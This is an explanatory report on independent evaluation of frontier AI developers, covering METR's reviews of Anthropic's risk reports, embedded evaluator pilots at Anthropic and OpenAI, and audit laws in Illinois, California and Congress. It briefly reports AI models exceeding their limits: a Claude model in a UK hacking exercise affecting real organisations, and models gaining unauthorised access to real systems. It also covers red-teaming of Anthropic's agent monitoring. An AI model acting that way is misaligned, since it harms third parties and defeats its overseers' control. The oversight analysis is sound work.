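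An evaluator with limited access has to take some of the lab's claims on trust. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to fill in an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A false answer could therefore have misled METR as well as its readers.

Developers also influence what evaluators publish. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally and see non-public evidence about the risks. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that METR used in its public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Most redacted documents give readers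 less assurance than this, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

### Private evaluators and government institutes

Four of the best-known evaluators differ in where their money comes from, but all of them need the labs' cooperation:

| Evaluator | What it is | Money and other interests | How it gets unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Asks the public for donations | Agreements with labs |
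| Apollo Research | Private organisation that studies whether models work against their developers | Also offers a monitoring product, Watcher | Agreements with labs |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the British government | Taxpayers | Agreements with labs |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of NIST, in the US Department of Commerce | Taxpayers | Agreements with labs |

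Neither government institute began with a legal right to inspect an unreleased model. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft federal bill from June 2026 would expand CAISI's role by having it license other evaluators.

A publicly funded institute does not need a lab's repeat business. In August 2026, the UK institute published a report that was unwelcome to Anthropic. The institute had given the company's Claude Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The report also reflected badly on the institute, which had deliberately left the test connected to the internet. This was the institute's standard practice at the time, but it has since stopped doing so.

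This test used a version of the model that the public can't get, without its usual hacking safeguards. The institute needed special access to run the test and still published a bad result. Anthropic responded in October with its own analysis of the runs, published alongside a further report by the institute.

However, governments have their own interests. The Department of Commerce exists partly to promote American business, and British ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain. A government can also cut an evaluator's budget, as the Pentagon did with its test office in 2025.

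### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's most informative review covers Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that the company's safeguards were at least somewhat likely to limit any harm.

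On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

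The difference in reasons matters because models keep getting more capable. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: a model able to cause one, misalignment, and a failure of the safeguards. The company and the reviewer agree about the first but not the others. In this invented example, each chance depends on the conditions above it, so multiplying the three gives the overall risk:

| | Company, current model | Reviewer, current model | Company, stronger model | Reviewer, stronger model |
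|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is able to cause a catastrophe | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Model is misaligned | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Safeguards fail | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall risk | 0.05% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 9% |

If "low" means below 1%, the company and the reviewer both rate the current model's risk as low, but only the company rates the stronger model's risk as low. A press release could truthfully say today that an independent evaluator agreed with the company, but it would leave out the disagreement that matters most for the next model.

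### What the withheld material changed

The METR reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change the overall verdict, because METR's agreement depended mainly on the models' limited abilities. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion as METR but trusted the monitoring too much.

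METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it gave readers reason to be less confident in Anthropic's argument. It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much its agreement can reassure anyone. Suppose that, before a review, there seems to be an 80% chance that the risk is low, and that reviewers always agree with the company when it is. If they would also agree 60% of the time when the risk was high, their agreement raises the 80% to only 87% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6)). If they would wrongly agree only 10% of the time, the same verdict raises it to 98%.

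Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but changed no conclusions. Anthropic's restraint counts in its favour, since the review was unflattering. But readers see only the reviews that a company allows to be published, so a veto can bias the public record even if the company seldom uses it.

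The review appeared in October, assessed the risk as of July, and did not delay a release. But it revealed a weakness in the monitoring for Anthropic to repair, which gives readers of the company's next risk report a reason to examine the safeguards closely.

### Other reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the company's first pilot report in 2025, when METR also agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

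Later reviews led to changes in the reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one received on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published that review along with an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

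A company can improve a weak argument by adding evidence it already has, without changing the model or its safeguards, so a better report doesn't necessarily mean a safer product. Reviewers who suggest improvements may also end up judging partly their own work, which NIST's definition of an impartial assessor rules out. METR reduces this problem by publishing its original review, with an appendix on the differences between the two versions. The deputy in the claims office could similarly have shown the agency's leaders the full results beside her summary.

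METR got much more access for its next review, in November 2026, which covered the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's August report. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

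METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July. This is closer to a changed conclusion than anything in the October review, because crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger action. Anthropic wrote the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. METR can disagree publicly but can't overrule Anthropic.

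### Promises of employee-like access

Evaluators had worked inside labs before the companies' chief executives promised to make it a regular practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

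In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the commitment and objects that Anthropic, unlike a supervised bank, can take away any authority its evaluator METR has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

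Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work under the new arrangement. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members have company hardware, a place to work and almost as much access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the article's headline. Anthropic therefore gave up for this work the veto it had held under the old terms, which applied to the review that METR published five days after the announcement.

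Anthropic uses this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work without helping attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the material and share their evidence and conclusions. It also wants them to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial condition, but its team depends on Anthropic operationally for this job, because it works on Anthropic's hardware, in Anthropic's offices, and with permission that Anthropic can withdraw.

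Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is more commercial. Anthropic lists Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. Kalkar and colleagues describe the arrangement as a partnership to create a full-service evaluation practice, and cite it as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for evaluation. Accenture has many other clients, so losing one lab would hurt it less than it would hurt a small evaluator. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may want good relations with a leading supplier. Accounting firms faced a similar problem when they sold consulting services to the companies they audited.

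Preparing for an outside evaluator can reveal problems before the evaluator starts testing. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Outside evaluators can also cause accidents. One outside partner had built the tests in all four cases, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

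Even an embedded team must rely heavily on the company's tools for a search of that size. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic's Claude model then examined more closely. Six people working full time would have needed about 12 years to read them at one minute each.

### OpenAI's pilot and the dispute over its terms

The four organisations in OpenAI's November pilot have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and may also test the company's monitoring. Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, making it more of an adviser than an evaluator.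 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Access varies by project. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three in METR's first trial at Anthropic. Apollo will get selected models, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to researchers. OpenAI will also supply the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests.

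The terms for publication have changed quickly:

| Work | What the evaluator sees | What the developer can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, though METR can say so |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Nearly what the company's own risk team sees | No veto over the risk analysis |
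| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Selected models, data and records | Ask for redactions of confidential information, and decline to confirm what staff said |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a finding. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. More unusually, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that managers had rushed a safety test, for example, Apollo would have to find records of it or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

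This rule has a sensible reason, since an employee may be wrong and OpenAI may know better. But it also gives the company influence over the kind of evidence that only an embedded evaluator can get. The right to report a refusal is a partial remedy, though readers won't know whether the refusal concerned something serious.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, and notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting the White House Accord, a separate agreement among AI companies, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He still welcomes it, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and he thinks the partners are credible. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so later agreements may be broader. Its protocol includes a dispute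 procedure, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict how soon someone can move between an evaluator and a company it has assessed.

### Two standards for outside evaluations

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms so that they don't have to bargain from scratch with each lab. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent evaluation, issued a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a credible independent evaluation needs:

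- Access: at least the freedom to put any questions to the model, and ideally access to its inner workings.
- Resources: enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
- Time: enough to do a thorough assessment.
- Analytic autonomy: control over the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- Transparency about the methods.

METR's October review would probably not meet AEF-1 if it applied. The reviewers worked from a document rather than the model, and Anthropic's veto limited their control over the results. But they were checking an argument and did not claim to have tested the model. Apollo's pilot does better on access and time. Apollo's autonomy is harder to judge, because it decides its own conclusions but OpenAI can withhold some of the evidence for them.

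Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 covers a single evaluation and assumes the evaluator already has access. They add questions about what happens before and after, such as whether evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval, and whether they can continue when the next model comes out. Meeting every AEF-1 condition one year doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will have access the next.

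Brundage and colleagues proposed a different kind of standard in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify, which depends largely on how far the auditor has to believe the company:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
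| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would make METR's two autumn reviews easier to compare. The October review relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written, so it belongs near the bottom of the scale. The November review drew on extensive non-public data and comes closer to AAL-2. METR concluded both times that the risks it examined were low, but in November it was probably more likely to notice if Anthropic had left something out. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a model can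 change within days.

Both standards come from people with a stake in them. The long list of contributors to the assurance levels includes staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, and more demanding standards would bring evaluators more access and more work. This interest does not make the conditions unreasonable, and evaluators are most likely to know how developers have obstructed them.

### Whether goodwill costs independence

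An embedded evaluator should find more faults than an outsider working through an ordinary account, but may feel less free to report them. In the earlier example, an outsider found 40% of a tool's faults and reported them all. If an embedded evaluator finds 70%, she will report more faults than the outsider as long as she reports over 57% of them (0.4/0.7). Embedding is therefore worthwhile even with a fair amount of self-censorship or redaction, unless the withheld faults are the serious ones.

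Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent at all, and also thinks it has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this situation to accounting, where the rules would generally treat auditors as having a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. Friendships with lab staff can help an evaluator find out whom to ask, but they also make a harsh report more awkward to write.

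Kalkar and colleagues worry more about the system than about any one evaluator. They say that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, and that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the embedded arrangements. They argue that if evaluation moves inside labs, on the labs' terms, it will serve developers' purposes and neglect the hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI.

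Evaluators reply that without this access they would miss the most important risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can examine just by chatting with a model. On independence, Apollo Research considers its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

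*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes firmer terms. Evaluators should see whatever the company's own risk assessors can see, and the company should give reasons if it refuses a request. The evaluators should work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every three months and take serious unresolved concerns to the board. The company should then publish its plans for acting on the recommendations. OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months fall short of continuous work, though they are much longer than the six-day investigation in the summer.

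Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that private access is enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they rarely make precise, checkable claims and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If so, an embedded evaluator can offer only an informed opinion that readers have to trust. Publishing the evidence would let other experts test that opinion, and would make the evaluator's friendships and need for future access matter less. Some evidence would still need to stay private for security reasons.

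METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and it then got more access for its next one. But the criticism did Anthropic little harm, because METR still agreed that the risk was low. An evaluator's independence would face a harder test if an embedded team concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, shortly before a release worth billions of dollars. The team could publish that conclusion if the company kept to its agreement, but the company could still release the model and decline to invite the team back.

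## Laws and proposals that limit the developer's choice of evaluator

Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires labs to have an evaluator every year, so they cannot stop inviting evaluators. California will approve evaluators but not require anyone to hire them, Connecticut has launched a pilot, and members of Congress have proposed a stricter bill. Illinois and California still let developers choose and pay their evaluators, a practice that a proposed pooled fund would end.

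### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but only Illinois requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

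The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an Illinois law, lets the developer choose the auditor and pay it. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent, but no state body approves auditors in advance. A developer could still hire the most lenient competent firm, and that firm could hope to be rehired the next year.

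The developer also largely sets the standard it is audited against. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, mainly that it publish a safety framework and follow it. The company writes that framework, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities, and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

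Illinois does more about access and publication. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. MORSECORP, the defence contractor that kept a bad score from the Pentagon for eleven months, would have broken a rule like this. But the company does the redacting, and the law entitles state officials only to the redacted version.

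The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The law gives neither the auditor nor the state the power to stop a company from using a model that the audit shows to be dangerous.

The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not include the outside auditor among these recipients. It may therefore not protect an employee who told an evaluator more than the company wanted, as OpenAI appears to believe Tomek Korbak did.

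### Approved evaluators in California

California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a public authority designates or licenses to check AI systems. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. The law expressly does not require AI developers, deployers or operators to use one.

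An independent verification organisation (IVO) may charge the company it assesses a market rate, provided the fee does not depend on the result. It proposes its own tests and methods when it applies to the state. Each year it must report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to report what it found.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier version of the bill in which a state commission would have written the standards for assessing AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records another in which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case. Dropping the presumption gave developers less reason to hire an evaluator, but it also made a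 lenient evaluator less useful to them.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit the AI controls a company needs to comply with California law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in what is being audited. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bans them from seeking one only during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

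In its report to the client, the auditor must disclose any gaps in the evidence or access it received, but AB 1405 does not require the client to publish the report. Registration and the threat of removal may deter obvious misconduct, but they are weaker protection against leniency, since Gujarat's auditors misreported pollution despite a similar system of certificates.

### Connecticut, Congress and the European code

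Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the law sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. This stops companies from setting their own pass mark, which neither Illinois nor California does. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can stay out. Companies have an incentive to join because they can use a successful verification as supporting evidence in a civil case.

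The federal FRONTIER Act would be compulsory. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two levels of outside checking, based on a company's finances over the previous three years:

- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would need an annual audit of its compliance.
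- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess the company's safeguards on an ongoing basis and could see unredacted records at any time.

The bill is the only one of these American measures that links an evaluator's finding to a power to stop a model. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, renewable after a new finding. But the developer would still hire the IVO, and presumably pay it, so the IVO might have to risk losing its biggest contract to report the danger.

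The bill's standard may also be easy to meet. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Under a literal reading, a model that brought $50 billion in benefits could pass even if it was certain to cause $2 billion in damage. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audits for these risks, which would displace the Illinois requirement.

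Developers can sign a 2025 European code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the code's general rule that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Under this rule, an outsider runs some tests, but the signatory still arranges them and the evaluator gets no power to stop a release. The rule is separate from the Act's conformity assessments for high-risk uses.

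The table shows who holds the main roles in Illinois, California and the federal bill:

| Measure | Picks the evaluator | Pays | Sets the criteria | Sees the results | Can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The state requires a framework, and the developer writes it | State and public, with redactions | Developer |
| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants one | Usually the company | Evaluator proposes methods to the state | Company, with no duty to publish | Company |
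| California AB 1405 | Company | Company | The law that the audit covers | Company, with no duty to publish | Company |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer, from a licensed pool | Developer, presumably | Congress and the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, for imminent catastrophic risks | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

### Organisations that use AI

None of these measures would require the claims office to let an outsider test its tool. The compulsory audits in Illinois and the federal bill, and the European rule on external evaluators, apply only to developers of the most powerful models. An agency or hospital could hire a Californian IVO but would not have to. AB 1405 could also affect organisations that use AI, if another California law required them to have an audit.

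Kalkar and colleagues think this focus is a mistake and would base the need for outside evaluation on how an organisation uses a tool. The same model might need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They would also require developers to share information with anyone evaluating a product built on their model. Michigan's unemployment agency lacked that kind of access when the state auditor asked about its algorithm.

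Extending compulsory evaluation in this way would require many more tests. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI for at least one business function. Lawmakers would have to limit the requirement, for example to uses that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

### How a pooled fund would assign evaluators

Even a compulsory audit leaves room for shopping if the developer picks the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should pay into a common fund, which would then choose the evaluators. Organisations that use AI would contribute later, as the system expanded to cover them. It would work as follows:

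1. **Collecting fees.** A law makes companies pay in advance. The fee rises with the expected work, which depends on how many kinds of model a company has, how much they change and how complex they are to assess. A public body approves the fund's budget.
2. **Designating evaluators.** An oversight body that does no evaluations itself decides who qualifies, and for what. An IVO approved to test AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test hacking abilities.
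3. **Assigning the work.** Qualified IVOs bid by submitting a plan that covers the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee with fixed terms first rejects inadequate plans, then compares the cost of the rest. If several IVOs are suitable, it rotates the work or holds a competition. The company can object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but can't choose a replacement.
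4. **Paying the evaluator.** The fund pays in stages, for example when the IVO has collected its data and when it delivers its report. Payment depends on using certified staff and following the plan, with reasons for any changes. The fund's administrator does not see the findings, so it cannot reward a favourable one.
5. **Checking quality.** The oversight body inspects some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that attract credible complaints. An IVO that reached unsupported conclusions must redo the work at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures stop it from getting new work and can cost it its status.

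The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Regulators and courts would decide what to do about the result. If the company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator could make a binding decision.

For the claims office, the fund would pick the consultancy and approve its test plan before anyone saw a result. The head of the office could not choose a firm willing to use only clean digital files. If the plan included old scans, the consultancy could not quietly drop them later.

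The number of qualified evaluators matters. Suppose there are five and one is lenient. A developer that can choose will hire the lenient one every year. If the fund assigns evaluators at random, the developer has a 20% chance of getting the lenient one in any year, and a 0.8% chance of getting it three years in a row (0.2³). With only two evaluators, those chances rise to 50% and 12.5%. The proposal relies on bids and rotation rather than a lottery, so a company might be able to predict its evaluator.

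### Objections and replies

There may not be enough qualified evaluators for any of these laws and proposals to work. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that does not exist. Kalkar and colleagues agree that there are few qualified evaluators and that the criteria and institutions needed to certify them do not yet exist. The Pentagon suspended outside cybersecurity checks partly because there were too few assessors.

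Illinois has far fewer companies to check than the Pentagon. Only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, and some of them may be too small for the Illinois law to apply. The delay until 2028 also gives auditors time to train. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several levels and specialities, and would let firms form consortia when no single firm has all the necessary skills. The shortage of auditors is a much stronger objection to requiring outside evaluations of every hospital's or employer's AI.

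The methods are also unsettled, so an honest and competent evaluator can still use a test that does not measure what it is supposed to. Kalkar and colleagues would introduce requirements gradually as researchers validate the methods, and make evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists. Illinois largely avoids this problem because its auditor can compare what a company did with what it promised, which is more like an ordinary compliance audit, but such an audit may reveal little about whether the model is safe. The FRONTIER Act would require a harder judgement, because an IVO would have to weigh a model's benefits against the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

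Developers also worry about security, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that people working on site may accidentally see sensitive information. It suggests vetting and supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take out of the building. On-site work can be safer than sending the same material to an outside office. But security rules can obstruct an audit. Illinois, for instance, lets developers restrict note-taking, which would make it harder for an auditor to support a finding that the company disputed. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body vet evaluators, so that a company could not use security as an excuse to withhold evidence. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how much protection is enough.

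Cost is less of a problem for the largest labs than for everyone else. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That figure excludes staff time, but it is less than 0.1% of the yearly revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. The more serious problem is that METR depended on the company it was investigating and used a model from the same family as one involved in the break-in. A pooled fund could pay for computing power from another supplier. Governments would also have costs. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

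Putting a public body in charge also creates a conflict of interest. A government that wants AI companies to grow could license friendly evaluators, and one hostile to a company could assign it hostile evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who licenses IVOs would be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, whose department promotes American business. The bill's safeguard is an annual GAO report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government, like the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, might be better protected from political changes. A law could also guarantee such a body an income, which the Pentagon's test office did not have in 2025.

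Companies and evaluators can influence the rules too. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, as the source of the bill. The final law requires engineers from competing AI companies to take part in the working groups that advise on standards. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law, according to Malackowski and Malackowski. Their support is a good reason to let people from outside the industry decide on the final standards, even though it does not prove that the law is weak and engineers from the labs know things that regulators need to learn.

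A pooled fund would do least to address the outlook that evaluators share with lab staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who describe the two groups as having overlapping social circles and similar ideas about which risks matter. If every evaluator overlooks the same kind of harm, assigning them at random makes no difference, and a second evaluator will probably overlook it too. A rule against owning shares in a client won't remove this kind of bias either. Teams that include nurses, caseworkers or people with disabilities might notice more, but researchers know little about how to detect the bias.

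### Which parts have been tried elsewhere

The closest test of a pooled fund is the Gujarat experiment, in which a similar reform sharply reduced false reports. The AI proposal differs in two ways that could matter. Evaluators would compete for work instead of being assigned it at random, and routine quality checks would review their work without necessarily repeating the test. An inspector might not notice an invented result in a well-written file, while a second measurement could expose it. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests but spend it only when there was a specific reason. Repeating a random share of evaluations would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

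The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support individual parts of their plan:

| Precedent | What it shows is possible | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator (PCAOB) | Companies pay compulsory fees for a body that inspects auditors | Paying the auditors themselves from the fund |
| US drug approval | Companies' fees pay for a review they do not control | Private evaluators, since government staff do the review |
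| UK financial regulator | The regulator can appoint an outside reviewer at a firm's expense | A common fund, since each firm pays for its own review |
| International Accord on factory safety | Clothing brands share the cost on a sliding scale | Compulsory payment, since brands choose to join |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust can separate a company's money from the people judging it | Lasting independence, since the trust needs more money from Meta |

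These examples show that the arrangements can operate, but not that they make evaluators more accurate. The car inspections in Chile are better evidence that evaluators are stricter when clients cannot choose them.

Nobody has tested binding arbitration over access to an AI model, or having evaluators bid for work with test plans. Illinois could provide some early evidence if it picked firms to repeat a random few of the audits that developers commission from 2028, then compared the results. Its law already lets the state charge large developers for administering the audit rules, but lawmakers would probably have to extend that power to cover the repeat audits.
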